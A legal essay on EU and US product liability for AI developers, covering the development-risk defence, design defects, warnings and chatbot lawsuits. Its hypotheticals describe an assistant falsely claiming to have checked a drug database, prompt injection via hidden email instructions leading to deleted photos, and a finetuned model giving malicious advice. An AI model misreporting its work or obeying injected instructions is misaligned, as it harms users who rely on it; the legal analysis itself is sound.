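Prompt injection is a known but unsolved risk. When an AI assistant reads a web page or an email, it may obey instructions that an attacker has hidden there. Researchers have described the problem publicly since 2022, and no available method reliably prevents it. If an assistant read such an email and deleted a family's photographs, the development-risk defense would fail even if the developer showed that the world's best laboratories had been unable to stop these attacks. The attacker's involvement would not reduce the developer's liability either, because EU law does not allow a reduction when a defect and a third party together cause the damage.

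If the attacker encodes the instruction in the rhythm of background music, a trick nobody has ever reported, the developer will argue that nobody could have discovered the defect. A 2009 German case suggests how a court might respond. A driver swerved onto the unpaved edge of a road, the side airbags went off, and the driver suffered a stroke. The Federal Court of Justice held that the relevant danger was the general risk of the chosen design, not the specific fault in that car. Engineers already knew that airbags could go off at the wrong time. By the same reasoning, the musical attack falls under the known risk of prompt injection.

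A surprising discovery is harder to classify. In February 2025, Betley and colleagues reported that they had trained a model to write insecure code without telling the user. In conversations unrelated to code, the model then produced malicious advice and claims that AI should enslave humans. Suppose a company had sold a coding assistant with this flaw, and its replies had encouraged a depressed user to take an overdose. (This example ignores that the new directive did not yet apply.) The defense would fail if the company released the assistant after the paper came out. If the injury happened before then, the company's case would be about as strong as an AI developer's could be.

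Even then it might lose, because anyone could have found the flaw by asking the model a few questions. In the bottle case, the German court wrote that the defense applies only if the possibility of detecting the danger did not yet exist, and here that possibility existed. But Whittaker, an Oxford legal scholar whom the High Court quoted, would apply the defense to a drug that nobody tested for a certain effect because nobody had reason to suspect it. The coding assistant seems closer to Whittaker's drug because, although the test was easy to run, hardly anyone would have thought of running it.

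The company also faces a second difficulty, because researchers had shown in 2023 that fine-tuning (extra training for a particular purpose) could weaken a model's refusals even when the training data was harmless. If a court describes the risk as "fine-tuning can undo safety training", the risk was known two years earlier.

| Failure | Broad description | Narrow description |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions hidden in an ordinary email | Known, so no defense | Known, so no defense |
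| Instructions hidden in the rhythm of music | "Models obey hidden instructions": no defense | "Models obey musical rhythms": defense possible |
| Malicious advice after training on insecure code, before February 2025 | "Fine-tuning can undo safety training": no defense | "Training on insecure code makes a model malicious": defense plausible |
| The same failure, after February 2025 | Known, so no defense | Known, so no defense |

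A very broad or very narrow description of the defect would decide every case. Describing it as "AI models behave unpredictably" would abolish the defense for AI, while describing it as "this prompt produces this answer" would let the defense excuse almost anything.

The Advocate General's opinion in the 1997 case offers one way to choose between a narrow and a broad description of the risk. It describes foreseeable risks as those a producer can protect itself against, either by "stepping up experimentation and research investment" or by buying insurance. An engineer who knew of the 2023 finding would have had reason to retest a model's refusals after fine-tuning, but probably not to ask a coding assistant for its opinion of humanity, so the narrower description seems fairer for research. The broad description is enough for insurance, because an insurer can sell a policy against AI misbehavior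 without knowing what form the misbehavior will take. The airbag case suggests that German courts, at least, will choose a fairly broad description.

### Unpredictability as a known risk

In an article on the Commission's 2022 proposal for the new directive, Izquierdo Grau argues that developers should never be able to use the defense for the unpredictability of AI, because any product that incorporates AI is somewhat unpredictable and so the risk cannot be unknown. Borghetti, a French legal scholar whom the article cites, similarly thinks that producers must accept a risk that is inherent in what they sell.

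The article also argues that AI is less unpredictable than people suppose, because a self-driving car bases its decisions on data from its own driving and from the rest of its fleet. This is less convincing, at least for language models, because the fact that a model's answers depend on its training data doesn't let anyone predict them. The claim that unpredictability is itself a known risk doesn't depend on this argument.

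Writing about automated vehicles in 2020, Chatzipanagiotis and Leloudas expected the defense to have "a key role", particularly for learning algorithms that turn out to be inadequate, despite its very high requirements. They recommended weighing the seriousness of the risk, the benefits of the product, and the cost and feasibility of a safer one. Izquierdo Grau replies that this confuses the defense with whether the product was defective. That seems right, because the feasibility of a safer car doesn't show whether anyone could have discovered the danger. Their prediction may still come true in a different form if feasibility helps developers at the earlier stage, when a court decides whether the product was defective.

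The European Union has come close to adopting the stricter position. Under one recital, a manufacturer that designs a product able to "develop unexpected behaviour" should remain liable when that behavior causes harm. But the recital explains the definition of a defect, not the defense, and recitals cannot override the articles. Excluding all unexpected behavior from the defense would also make it nearly useless for AI, and the legislators could have written that exclusion directly.

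### The safety people are entitled to expect

Under Article 7, a product is defective if it lacks the safety that a person is entitled to expect or that the law requires. Courts in the European Union must consider all the circumstances, including the product's design, its foreseeable use, any ability to continue learning, and relevant safety requirements. A product is not defective merely because the manufacturer or someone else later sells a better one.

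This gives developers a second chance to argue that nothing better was possible. A company that loses the development-risk defense on prompt injection can still say that the public isn't entitled to expect an assistant that nobody knows how to build. That argument would also be easier to make than the defense, because the injured person must prove the defect.

In the blood case, Burton held in the High Court that the difficulty or cost of avoiding a danger was irrelevant to whether a product was defective, because people expect safe blood even when safety is hard to achieve. A product with a known danger could be acceptable only if the public fully knew about the danger and accepted it, as with alcohol. Doctors had known about the hepatitis C risk but rarely told patients. Burton admitted that his approach might be more complicated for products whose standard design was dangerous than for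 an occasional bad bag of blood. In artificial hip cases in 2016 and 2018, English judges departed from this approach and accepted that avoidability could be relevant.

The German airbag ruling is closer to those later cases. The carmaker had to use the safety measures that the latest science and technology made possible, and following industry custom was not enough. But an alternative design counted only once it was ready for mass production. If a serious danger remained, the maker had to weigh the risks against the benefits in deciding whether to sell the product at all, and it might also have to warn drivers.

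A court applying this to prompt injection would ask which protections were ready to use. Filters, limits on what an assistant may do without permission, and a confirmation step before deletions would probably qualify, but a promising method that had worked only on a small research model would not. If the developer had adopted the available measures, the claim might fail even though the risk was known, unless the court decided that the assistant was too dangerous to sell.

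Burton's approach would be harder on the developer, and the outcome would depend on what the public knows and accepts. Most users have probably heard that chatbots make things up, but far fewer know that their assistant can follow instructions contained in an email. An on-screen notice might help, but under the European Union's recitals a company cannot avoid liability "simply by listing all conceivable side effects".

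A developer that breaks a mandatory safety rule may face a presumption that its product is defective. Compliance does not rule out a finding of defect, but a court may treat it as evidence of what the public can expect. The Commission's definition of the state of the art as accepted good practice could therefore affect liability through Article 7, even though it does not apply to the development-risk defense.

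### Hosted models and released weights

How long a developer must keep up with new knowledge depends on how it distributes the model. Under Article 4(5), a product is within the manufacturer's control if the manufacturer can supply software updates, itself or through someone else. A model that runs on the developer's own servers clearly meets this test because the developer can change it overnight.

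Suppose two companies release the same flawed coding assistant in January. One hosts it, and the other lets people download the weights, which are the numbers that make up the trained model. Researchers describe the flaw in February, and both assistants injure someone in June. On the stricter reading of the timing rule, the hosting company can't use the defense, because researchers described the flaw while the company still controlled the product. The other company will argue that its control ended when people downloaded the weights, so only what people could have known in January counts.

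That argument may fail because the European Union defines control by the ability to supply updates, and a company can always post corrected weights on its website. Under a literal reading, the company would keep control for as long as it could post them. The recitals would protect the company if it posted a correction and the owner of the downloaded copy failed to install it. If it posted nothing, the outcome would depend on whether a court thinks offering a new file counts as updating the old one.

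Manufacturers can normally escape liability by showing that a defect probably arose after the product went on the market. Article 11(2) removes this defense if the defect comes from software, an update or a substantial modification within their control, or from the lack of an update needed to keep the product safe. The European Union does not require companies to supply updates, but a company that could have supplied a necessary one and didn't can be liable for the result. The hosting company therefore loses this defense as well. It may still use the development-risk defense for a flaw in an update if nobody could have discovered that flaw.

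When a developer releases a model's weights, other people can retrain it. Someone who substantially modifies the model outside the original developer's control and then supplies it counts as the manufacturer of the modified product. The original developer can argue that the defect came from the retraining. The injured person may reply that guardrails anyone could remove in an afternoon were a defect from the start, and that developers knew about the problem.

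Free and open-source software that a developer supplies outside any commercial activity is exempt altogether. The exemption would not cover a company that charges for the software, or that collects users' personal data in exchange for it and uses the data for anything beyond improving the software's security or compatibility. A business that builds an exempt model into a commercial product can be liable for its defects.

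These rules give a developer some reason to release a model's weights, because later discoveries may then no longer count against its defense. The effect is probably small, since hosting is profitable and a developer that gives up control of a dangerous model can no longer fix it. But it is odd that the company best able to respond to new findings has the weakest defense. One justification is that a hosting company can act on what it learns, so holding it liable is more likely to prevent injuries.

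The release date also determines which directive applies. The 1985 directive still governs products that were on the market before the new one began to apply, so a model released in November 2026 starts under the old rules, where lawyers have long disputed whether software is a product. A substantial update would probably bring the model under the new rules, because the new directive's recitals treat a substantially modified product as newly placed on the market when the modification happens. The same applies to an AI system that changes substantially through continuous learning.

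### Countries without the defense

Article 18 lets member states exclude the development-risk defense. A country may keep an existing exclusion if it notifies the Commission by 9 December 2026. It may also introduce a new one, but only for specific categories of products, for reasons of public interest, and no more broadly than necessary. It must notify the Commission of any new exclusion and wait up to six months for a non-binding opinion.

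The Commission's 2022 proposal would have removed this choice. The governments restored it during negotiations, which Izquierdo Grau considers essential if countries are to stop AI companies from using the defense. The drawback is that a developer's liability for the same failure could differ from one country to the next.

Under the old directive, Luxembourg and Finland excluded the defense entirely, according to the High Court in 2001. Izquierdo Grau lists narrower exclusions in Spain, for medicines and food, and in France and Germany, for blood and pharmaceutical products. If Luxembourg and Finland keep their general exclusions, these will presumably apply to AI now that software counts as a product. The narrower exclusions would not cover a chatbot. A country that wanted to deny the defense to AI developers in particular could try to show that AI systems are a specific category and that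 the public interest requires the exclusion.

Member states also have until 9 December 2026 to bring their national laws into line with the directive. On 5 December both deadlines were four days away, so the final set of exclusions was still open. The directive still binds a country that misses the deadline, but injured people there may find it harder to get compensation, because a directive imposes no duties on private companies until the country turns it into national law. Until then, judges can only interpret existing national law to match the directive as far as that law's wording allows.

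### What the defense rewards

For a known but unsolved risk, the German and English reading makes a developer's liability nearly strict once a court finds a defect. In the numerical example, the firm then pays for both the filter and the research. If the court decides under Article 7 that the public could expect no more than the filter, the firm has no financial reason to do the research. The definition of a defect therefore probably affects incentives more than the development-risk defense does for the problems that most need deep safety work. The German rule about designs ready for mass production favors surface mitigation, because the designs that are ready are mostly of that kind.

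For new risks, the defense encourages a hosting developer to follow published research closely, test its models for each new failure and fix them quickly. This work is useful, but much of it would consist of adding filters for the failures reported in the latest paper. A developer that does deep work, using training methods that prevent whole classes of failure, would be less exposed when the next paper reports a new one. This advantage would be greatest where courts describe risks broadly, because a developer could then lose the defense over a failure that nobody had specifically reported and that it had no filter for.

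The developer can also buy insurance, as the Advocate General suggested. This can encourage research if insurers charge less to developers who understand their models better, because the savings offset part of the research cost. But if insurers look mainly at filters and test reports, which are easier to check, developers will have a reason to invest in those first.

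## US law: alternative designs, warnings and industry custom

The United States has no counterpart to the EU's Article 11. Product liability there is mostly state law, and the limits of knowledge and technology can affect whether a design was defective, whether the maker should have warned of a danger, and whether the maker was careless. Some states have also passed statutes with their own rules on how these limits count.

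In a hypothetical case, a man who takes a blood thinner asks an AI assistant whether he can safely add a common painkiller. The assistant says it checked a drug database and found no problem, but it never opened the database. He takes both drugs and is hospitalized with internal bleeding.

His lawyer could point out that a rival's assistant has a filter that withholds any answer about drug interactions unless the system's logs show a lookup, and that the developer could have built the same filter. The lawyer could also argue that the model should not deceive people about its own work on any subject. Researchers have publicly documented this risk, but no available method reliably prevents such deception.

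### A safer design that someone could have used

The American Law Institute, a private body of judges, lawyers and scholars, publishes "restatements" of the law that courts often follow. Under section 2(b) of its 1998 Third Restatement on products liability, a design is defective if a reasonable alternative design would have reduced a foreseeable risk and the product was not reasonably safe without it. The injured person normally has to prove that such an alternative existed.

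The lawyer can easily show that the filter was a feasible alternative by pointing to the rival's product and asking what the filter costs and how many harmless answers it blocks. Under the Restatement's comments, the lawyer's expert doesn't have to build a prototype, and a court may accept a design that no manufacturer has used. But the expert has to describe a design that would have worked, and nobody can yet describe a fix for deception well enough to show that it would have prevented this answer and left the assistant useful.

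Some inventions fall between these two cases because they exist but are not yet on sale. *Boatland of Houston, Inc. v. Bailey*, a 1980 Texas Supreme Court case, arose after Samuel Bailey's fishing boat hit a tree stump in May 1973 and threw him into the water. The boat circled back with its motor running, and the propeller killed him. His family argued that the boat should have had a kill switch, a cord that connects the driver to the ignition and stops the motor if the driver falls out.

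Racing boats had used homemade kill switches for thirty years. The inventor George Horton began developing a commercial one in November 1972, and it needed no technical breakthrough. But Horton kept the idea to himself until he obtained a patent in 1974, and several witnesses testified that kill switches were not for sale when the dealer sold Bailey's boat in March 1973. The jury did not find the boat defective.

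The Texas Supreme Court upheld the result. It treated feasibility as a matter of degree that depends on cost, the product's usefulness and the time needed to put an invention into use. The family could rely on a design that was only "capable of being developed", and the dealer could answer that no such switch was on the market. The court distinguished this kind of evidence from evidence of industry custom. It also wrote in a footnote that the state of the art is not a defense in itself, so a jury weighs it with the other evidence. A dissenting justice objected that what a retailer could buy was irrelevant. If switches were unavailable only because manufacturers did not customarily fit them, the justice argued, the evidence would let manufacturers set their own standard.

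A safety method that a rival laboratory has tested but not disclosed resembles Horton's switch before the patent. A published method that has worked on a small research model is a somewhat better alternative, but the developer can still point to the time and expense of adapting it to a large one. *Boatland* therefore leaves some room for claims based on deep safety work, but less as the work gets further from practical use.

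### California's two tests

California courts use an approach that is more generous to injured people. It comes from the state Supreme Court's decision in *Barker v. Lull Engineering Co* (1978). Ray Barker, a substitute operator with little training, was lifting lumber with a high-lift loader on sloping ground when the load seemed to tip. He jumped off the loader, and a falling piece of lumber hit him. His experts said that the loader should have had stabilizing arms, a seat belt and a roll bar. The maker's expert replied that no competing loader of similar height had stabilizing arms, though one competitor offered them as an option on a taller model.

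The California Supreme Court set out two ways to prove a design defect. A product is defective if it is less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect when someone uses it in a foreseeable way. It is also defective if its design caused the injury and the maker fails to prove that the benefits of the design outweigh the risks. The feasibility of a safer design is only one factor in the second test, along with the gravity and likelihood of the danger, the cost of a better design and its drawbacks. The court put the burden of proof in that test on the maker because the maker knows most about these technical matters, and it allowed the jury to judge the design with hindsight.

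The two tests "do not serve as defenses to one another", according to *CACI No. 1203. Strict Liability*, a standard jury instruction from the Judicial Council of California. So a developer can't defeat a claim based on consumer expectations by proving that nobody knew how to build anything safer. The patient could simply argue that when an assistant says it has checked a database, an ordinary user expects that it has.

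The developer would cite *Soule v. General Motors*, a 1994 decision in which the same court reserved the consumer test for cases where jurors know from everyday experience how safe a product should be. Jurors have no everyday experience of how a language model works, but they have plenty of experience with people who falsely claim to have looked something up, so the patient's argument seems fairly strong.

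Low expectations do not protect the developer either. The *Barker* court cited an earlier case in which a power mower with an unguarded hole could be defective even though any buyer could see the hole. If the public comes to expect chatbots to lie about their work, the patient can still use the second test. In the English blood case, by contrast, Burton thought a danger the public knew about and accepted might not make a product defective.

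Under the second test, the fact that no one knows how to fix deception would help the developer but would not decide the case. A jury could still find that an assistant this unreliable should not have been answering drug questions at all. The developer has to justify whatever risk remains after the filter, so anything that reduces the risk helps its defense, including research. This test is about as close as American design law comes to rewarding deep safety work on an unsolved problem.

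### Warnings about dangers nobody knew

A warning costs almost nothing to add, so disputes about missing warnings are usually about what the maker could have known. In the New Jersey Supreme Court's *Beshada v. Johns-Manville Products Corp.* (1982), asbestos companies claimed that until the 1960s doctors thought asbestos endangered only workers in asbestos textile mills, because those workers breathed much more dust than people in places such as shipyards. The court assumed for the sake of argument that this was true and still struck the defense.

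The New Jersey Supreme Court hoped to encourage safety research, but it also doubted that a trial could establish what was knowable. Experts in the history of science would have to speculate about what somebody could have discovered in a given year. Because knowledge depends partly on how much an industry has spent on research, they would also have to estimate what the industry would have discovered if it had spent enough. That estimate would be especially hard to make for AI, because developers have so much control over the research.

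In *Feldman v. Lederle Laboratories* (1984), a case about an antibiotic that stained teeth, the New Jersey Supreme Court largely restored the state-of-the-art defense. But it held the manufacturer to the knowledge of an expert in the field, and it counted complaints from doctors and consumers, as well as scientific papers, as sources of that knowledge.

Lederle's own letters hurt its case. In November 1962 it proposed to the Food and Drug Administration that all its drugs of this type carry a warning about tooth discoloration. The agency replied that there was almost no clinical evidence against this particular drug, and Lederle sold it without the warning until December 1963. The New Jersey Supreme Court found overwhelming evidence that the company knew of the danger by the end of 1962 and ordered a new trial. The agency's rules had not prevented Lederle from adding a warning sooner. User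 complaints and red-teamers' reports could similarly show what an AI developer knew, even while regulators were undecided.

In *In re Asbestos Litigation* (1986), the U.S. District Court for the District of New Jersey held that *Beshada* still barred asbestos manufacturers from using the state-of-the-art defense under New Jersey law.

The California Supreme Court took the *Feldman* side in another asbestos case, *Anderson v. Owens-Corning Fiberglas Corp* (1991). Carl Anderson, an electrician, had worked near asbestos insulation at a naval shipyard from 1941 to 1976. The court let manufacturers present evidence that nobody could have known of the danger, because otherwise manufacturers would become insurers of everyone who used their products. In an earlier case about prescription drugs, the court had worried that liability for unknowable risks would discourage companies from developing better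 products.

*Anderson* measures knowledge by the best scientific understanding that was generally recognized at the time. This is easier on developers than the Advocate General's view in Europe, under which a single dissenting opinion can make a risk foreseeable. In California, one blog post predicting that assistants would fabricate database lookups would probably not be enough to make that risk knowable, but a series of replicated experiments would be.

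Massachusetts was one of the last states to stop presuming that a seller knew of every risk. Its Supreme Judicial Court dropped the presumption in *Vassallo v. Baxter Healthcare Corp.* (1998), a case about silicone breast implants. Under the new rule, a maker is not liable for failing to warn of a risk that was not reasonably foreseeable at the time of sale or that reasonable testing could not have revealed. Courts still hold the maker to an expert's standard of knowledge, and it must warn buyers of dangers it discovers after the sale.

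Later US courts, like European ones, have had to decide how precisely to describe the risk. The First Circuit, a federal appeals court, described it narrowly when it applied Massachusetts law to a school contaminated by PCBs, toxic chemicals in its caulk. It held that Monsanto, which had sold the PCBs to the caulk's manufacturer, was not liable for breach of warranty because in 1969 the company could not reasonably have foreseen that PCBs would escape from caulk into the air at dangerous levels. The German court in the airbag case would more likely have asked whether anyone knew that PCBs could escape and harm people.

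None of this would help the developer in the invented case, because it already knew that its model sometimes claims to have done work it skipped. The usual notice that "AI can make mistakes" may also be inadequate, since a reader would take it to mean wrong facts, not checks that were never done. A more specific warning would be an obvious fix, but it would leave the model just as deceptive and would not fully protect the developer. Under the Restatement's comments, a warning is no substitute for a safer design that the maker could reasonably have adopted, so the patient could still sue over the missing filter.

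### What other developers do

Under negligence law, the patient must show that the developer was careless. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), a famous case about industry custom, tugboats lost two barges of coal in an Atlantic storm. The crews would have heard the weather forecast in time with working radio receivers, which were cheap, but most tug companies didn't supply them. Judge Learned Hand held the tugs liable anyway, writing that an entire trade "may have unduly lagged in the adoption of new and available devices".

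Custom therefore affects the two sides differently. *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance* (van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung, 2024) points out that courts treat a failure to follow an industry's safety practices as strong evidence of negligence. Following those practices, however, does not guarantee a company will win. The patient's case would be easy if most developers used the database filter, but if only one rival used it, the lawyer would compare the filter to the radios.

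Hand's rule was about devices that tug companies could already buy. Choi (2024) draws a similar limit for AI in *Negligence Liability for AI Developers*. On this view, a reasonable developer must know the techniques in common use and may have to do better than a lagging industry, but need not use cutting-edge research that is not well established in practice. A cure for deception that nobody had yet found would be even further from established practice.

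Choi nevertheless wants courts to examine what developers do, because product liability and much AI regulation focus on the technology and let engineers distance themselves from the harm. In a negligence case, courts look at how people designed, tested and maintained a system. They could therefore consider some deep safety work that a comparison of designs would miss. In the patient's case, a jury might learn that engineers saw the model inventing lookups before release and that nobody tried to find out why. The lawyer would still have to show that an investigation would probably have prevented the injury, perhaps by leading the company to turn off drug advice.

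There is no consensus on what careful AI development looks like. Choi notes that, according to the US government's framework for managing AI risks, there isn't even agreement on how to measure those risks. Courts could address this by judging AI developers as they judge doctors, by the customs of their profession. A doctor is not negligent for following a recognized minority school of thought. Experts would have to explain the AI industry's customs in court, and some practices would still be unacceptable by anyone's standard.

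A professional standard would help an inventor who replaces the usual filter with something better, if enough experts supported the new method. But it would also weaken *The T.J. Hooper*. If every developer neglected research on deception, that neglect would be the custom, and a court would have little basis for criticizing it.

### State statutes and duties after the sale

Many legislatures have written their own rules on the state of the art. In Texas, the injured person must prove there was a safer alternative design, according to CLM's *Texas Product Liability Resources*, a guide from an association of claims professionals. The statute requires the alternative to have been feasible "by the application of existing or reasonably achievable scientific knowledge". In an AI case, an expert might persuade a jury that a way to prevent the system's deception was "reasonably achievable" if researchers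 had already published most of the necessary techniques, but a hope that more research would have produced one is unlikely to be enough.

New Jersey's 1987 statute protects a manufacturer if there was no "practical and technically feasible alternative design" when the product left its control. It makes an exception for a product that is egregiously unsafe, has little or no usefulness, and either poses dangers its users could not be expected to know about or threatens other people. A general-purpose assistant is plainly useful, so the exception would not apply. The patient could still sue over the lack of a filter that was feasible at the time, but not over the lack of a cure that did not yet exist.

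Colorado's courts presume that a product was not defective if it conformed to "the state of the art, as distinguished from industry standards". The injured person can try to rebut the presumption. A developer that merely did what its competitors did would not earn it, so this wording offers more encouragement to firms that do better than the custom. The three statutes use similar vocabulary, but one gives the injured person something to prove, another gives the manufacturer a nearly complete answer, and the last only gives it a head start. (A federal bill, the AI LEAD Act, would add a national standard.)

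The developer's duties can continue after the sale. Under section 10 of the Third Restatement, a seller must warn customers about a danger it learns of later if the risk is serious enough to justify the effort and the seller can identify and reach people who probably don't know about it. An AI company can usually show a message to every user the next time they log in, so it would have trouble arguing that a warning was impractical. But under section 11, a seller generally has no duty to recall or repair a product unless the government orders it to, although a seller that voluntarily begins a recall can be liable for carrying it out carelessly.

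That distinction works better for boats than for hosted models. If a developer releases a model in January, a researcher discovers a cure for deception in March, and the assistant misleads the patient in June, the developer might argue that no feasible alternative existed at release. The lawyer might reply that the developer supplied the product again each time its servers produced an answer, and that it should have used the cure by June. A court that accepted the reply would be applying something close to the EU rule on products within the manufacturer's control. If the developer adds the cure after the injury, a separate rule of evidence limits how the lawyer can use that fact.

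### Whether this rewards only surface work

On these facts, a developer with a filter and a well-worded warning could answer most of what the patient's lawyer can prove. The developer looks much like the firm in the numerical example that spends 5 on a filter and owes nothing for the remaining 60 of harm. US law may still give developers some reason to do safety work that goes deeper than filters and warnings.

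The Restatement's comments allow a court to find a design defective, even if the injured person can't describe an alternative, when the product is so dangerous that selling it at all is unreasonable. The standard examples are novelties such as exploding cigars. The *Beshada* court reasoned similarly that if a product does more harm than good, there is no need to ask whether the maker could have made it safer. This reasoning doesn't fit an assistant that helps millions of people write letters, but it is more plausible if the injured person's lawyer describes the product more narrowly, as an unsupervised source of drug advice that invents its safety checks. A developer in that position could keep selling the assistant only if it solved the underlying problem or withdrew the feature.

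The developer could also have delayed the release. In *Boatland*, kill switches went on sale about a year after the dealer sold Bailey's boat, so a manufacturer that delayed its new boats by a year could have fitted them. Nobody proposed this as an alternative design, and courts are reluctant to treat not selling a product as a safer version of it. Negligence law is more flexible, and Van der Merwe and colleagues think a developer could be liable if it releases a powerful model without carefully evaluating its potential for misuse and a criminal then uses the model to build a computer worm. But Weil's comparison with drivers is a reason for doubt, since courts tend to examine how carefully someone carried out an activity, not whether they should have done it at all.

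A more limited release is an easier alternative to prove. The developer could have launched the assistant but made it refuse questions about drug interactions until its answers were reliable. The refusal is a surface mitigation, but it would have protected the patient and given the developer a commercial reason to solve the problem, because it would lose customers to anyone who solved it first.

The most promising argument for deep safety work is that research creates new alternative designs. Once one laboratory demonstrates a practical way to stop AI systems from deceiving people, plaintiffs' lawyers can cite it against every developer that doesn't adopt it, which would in effect raise the legal standard for the whole industry.

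Whether this encourages anyone to make the discovery depends on who profits from it. In the numerical example, the research costs 20 and saves the developer nothing in damages if courts accept the filter as enough. But suppose the research succeeds and cuts the remaining harm from 60 to 12, and courts then expect a rival with a similar product to use the cure. A rival that refused would be liable for the 48 of harm that the cure would have prevented, so it would pay up to 48 for a license. With a one-half chance of success, the expected fee is up to 24, more than the 20 spent on research.

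The invention has to be known well enough for courts to expect its use, and the inventor has to be able to charge for it. Horton's patent met both conditions. Training methods are harder to own, because rivals can often copy the idea from a paper and it is difficult to tell from the outside how someone trained a model. If the developer publishes the solution for free, it has paid 20 to raise the standard that everyone, including itself, has to meet, so it might prefer to leave the problem to universities.

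### Negligence or strict liability

Weil proposes strict liability, which courts already impose for abnormally dangerous activities such as storing explosives in a city. Weil would have courts extend it to the development of advanced AI systems with unpredictable capabilities. The patient would then not have to prove that a better design existed or that an engineer was careless. The developer would pay for the harm that the filter missed, and in the numerical example this makes the research worth paying for.

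In deciding whether an activity is abnormally dangerous, courts consider how far reasonable care can reduce the danger, along with how large the danger is, how valuable the activity is and how common it is in the community. Because there is no cure for deception in AI, a plaintiff can't point to an alternative design, which weakens a claim about the assistant's design. But the same lack of a cure strengthens the claim that the activity is abnormally dangerous, since a serious risk remains even when everyone is careful.

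Van der Merwe and colleagues note, however, that courts are quite hesitant to add to the list of abnormally dangerous activities, and that they typically do not apply the rule to manufacturers once a dangerous object has left their possession. A developer that has released its model's weights could rely on the second point, but one that hosts its model would have trouble doing so. A court might also hesitate to put a chatbot that answers questions about painkillers in the same category as dynamite, even if it could imagine future systems that belong there.

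Ramakrishnan's 2026 article, *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence*, offers a qualified defense of negligence, partly because it can adapt to systems that do many different things and keep changing, and partly because it takes better account of benefits to people other than the developer. Suppose the assistant is worth 150 to society, but the developer can collect only 50 of that from customers. With the filter, which costs 5, the assistant still causes 60 in harm. Society would gain 85, but under strict liability the developer would lose 15 and would not release the assistant. A court applying negligence law can count the full 150.

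Herbosch (2025), in *Liability for AI Agents*, likewise argues that benefits to outsiders are one of the few features that distinguish some AI systems from traditional products. This point is strongest when a developer is deciding whether to release a system and weaker once the system is on sale.

Ramakrishnan would also change negligence law in two ways. Courts would recognize more claims for economic and emotional injuries when a model does something much like a serious wrong committed by a person. They would adopt a malfunction doctrine like the one in product liability. If a model does something closely resembling a crime or an intentional wrong, or clearly violates legitimate expectations of safety, the injured person could take the case to a jury without further evidence that the developer was careless.

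The patient could benefit from this, since falsely claiming to have checked a drug's safety looks a lot like fraud. The lawyer would no longer have to find a rival's filter or invent a fix. The developer could face trial over any serious deception, whatever the subject, so it would have more reason to reduce deception in general than to block it one topic at a time. The strength of that extra incentive would depend on what juries accepted as a defense, and it would mostly disappear if a long list of filters and tests satisfied them.

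Ramakrishnan's defense has substantial qualifications. Tort liability of any kind may discourage developers from investigating and disclosing new risks, though society depends on them to find those risks. The article concludes that the government or independent experts must also supervise the work before anyone is hurt. Choi objects to strict liability for a different reason. Its great advantage is supposed to be that it forces the party with the best information to use it, but if developers don't know how to prevent the harm at a reasonable cost, strict liability only penalizes them. This objection holds for what developers know today, but the economic case for strict liability depends on what they might learn, and therefore on whether research into problems like deception has a reasonable chance of success.

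### When adding a filter creates liability

Mark Geistfeld, a law professor at New York University, argues in an article posted in July 2026 that strict liability may already apply to AI safeguards by accident. He leads the American Law Institute's project on civil liability for AI, so his argument could influence the institute's next guidance to courts. The institute's blog, The ALI Adviser, published a summary.

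The Third Restatement treats a malfunction like a manufacturing defect, as a departure from the intended design that makes the maker strictly liable. An airbag is designed to inflate in response to particular physical triggers, so if it does and a passenger is still hurt, it has not malfunctioned. But developers typically write AI safety measures as goals, such as "filter harmful content". Any harmful content that gets through then departs from the intended design, even if no filter could have caught it. Geistfeld calls the resulting liability a "perfection tax" because it penalizes developers for adding imperfect safeguards.

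The numerical example shows how the tax could work. A developer without a filter causes 100 of harm. Injured people can prove that the filter was a reasonable alternative, but they recover only for the 40 it would have prevented. If the developer installs the filter and every failure counts as a malfunction, it pays 5 for the filter and 60 for the remaining harm, or 65. Adding the research lowers the total to 61, so the tax rewards deep safety work by developers that have a filter. But leaving out the filter is still the cheapest choice, because the developer then pays only 40.

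Geistfeld proposes returning to section 402A of the Second Restatement, the 1965 rule from which modern strict product liability developed. Geistfeld reads the rule as a kind of warranty imposed by tort law, under which a product was defective if it malfunctioned in a way that frustrated consumers' expectations. A court applying this rule would ask whether the filter performed more dangerously than consumers expected. Consumers who have been adequately warned do not expect a filter to catch everything, so a single failure would not be enough to make the developer liable.

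The diagnosis depends on a debatable reading of what a developer intends. An airbag's maker also aims to protect passengers, but courts do not treat every injury as a departure from the airbag's intended design. A court could similarly decide that a filter's intended design is the program its engineers chose to release, including an error rate they had measured and accepted. A filter that missed one harmful answer in a hundred, as its designers expected, would then be working as intended. Developers could encourage this reading by writing down the error rate in advance.

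Other scholars would welcome somewhat more strictness. Herbosch sees a compelling case for treating inadequate training data as a manufacturing defect. State-of-the-art defenses generally do not apply to manufacturing defects, so a developer could be liable for gaps in its data that nobody knew how to find. Unlike the perfection tax, this liability would apply whether or not the developer had added a filter, so it would not discourage developers from adding one.

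The remedy also relies heavily on warnings. If a warning lowers what consumers expect, a developer could reduce its liability by publishing a frank description of its filter's weaknesses, which is cheaper than fixing them. The *Barker* court rejected consumer expectations as the only test because it did not want the public's low opinion of a dangerous product to reduce the maker's responsibility. Warnings also don't help people who never see them, such as a pedestrian hit by a self-driving car. Geistfeld's test would fit the patient's case better, because the patient was a user and could have read a warning. He would win if he reasonably believed that the database check had happened, and he would probably lose if the screen had displayed a clear enough warning that the assistant sometimes makes up its checks.

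## What chatbot lawsuits ask developers to do

Families have been suing chatbot companies since 2024. Their complaints name the safeguards they think the companies should have used, so they are the most direct evidence of what AI developers are asked to do under liability law. But a complaint is only one side's account, and a judge who lets a case proceed at an early stage assumes that the alleged facts are true.

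### Garcia v. Character Technologies

Character.AI is an app for talking to AI characters. According to the lawsuit described in Law360's *Google, Character.AI Can't Escape Suit Over Teen's Suicide*, Sewell Setzer began using it shortly after he turned 14 in April 2023, and his mental health soon declined severely. In his last exchange with one character, he asked whether she wanted him to come home, and the chatbot answered yes. He killed himself moments later. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued the company, its founders and Google.

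Garcia's main complaint was that the chatbots seemed too human. Center for Humane Technology's *Litigation Case Study*, which is sympathetic to her, notes that the company advertised "AI that feels alive" and that her lawyers argued the design was not reasonably safe for minors. The safer alternatives that follow from her complaint are a chatbot that seems less like a person or an app that keeps children out.

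According to Quimbee's *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc*, the defendants replied that the chatbot's output was protected speech, or else that the app was a service, not a product. On 21 May 2025, Judge Anne Conway let the product liability claims continue. She was "not prepared to hold" that a language model's output is speech. She also treated the app as a product, but only for claims about defects in the app, not claims about "ideas or expressions" within it.

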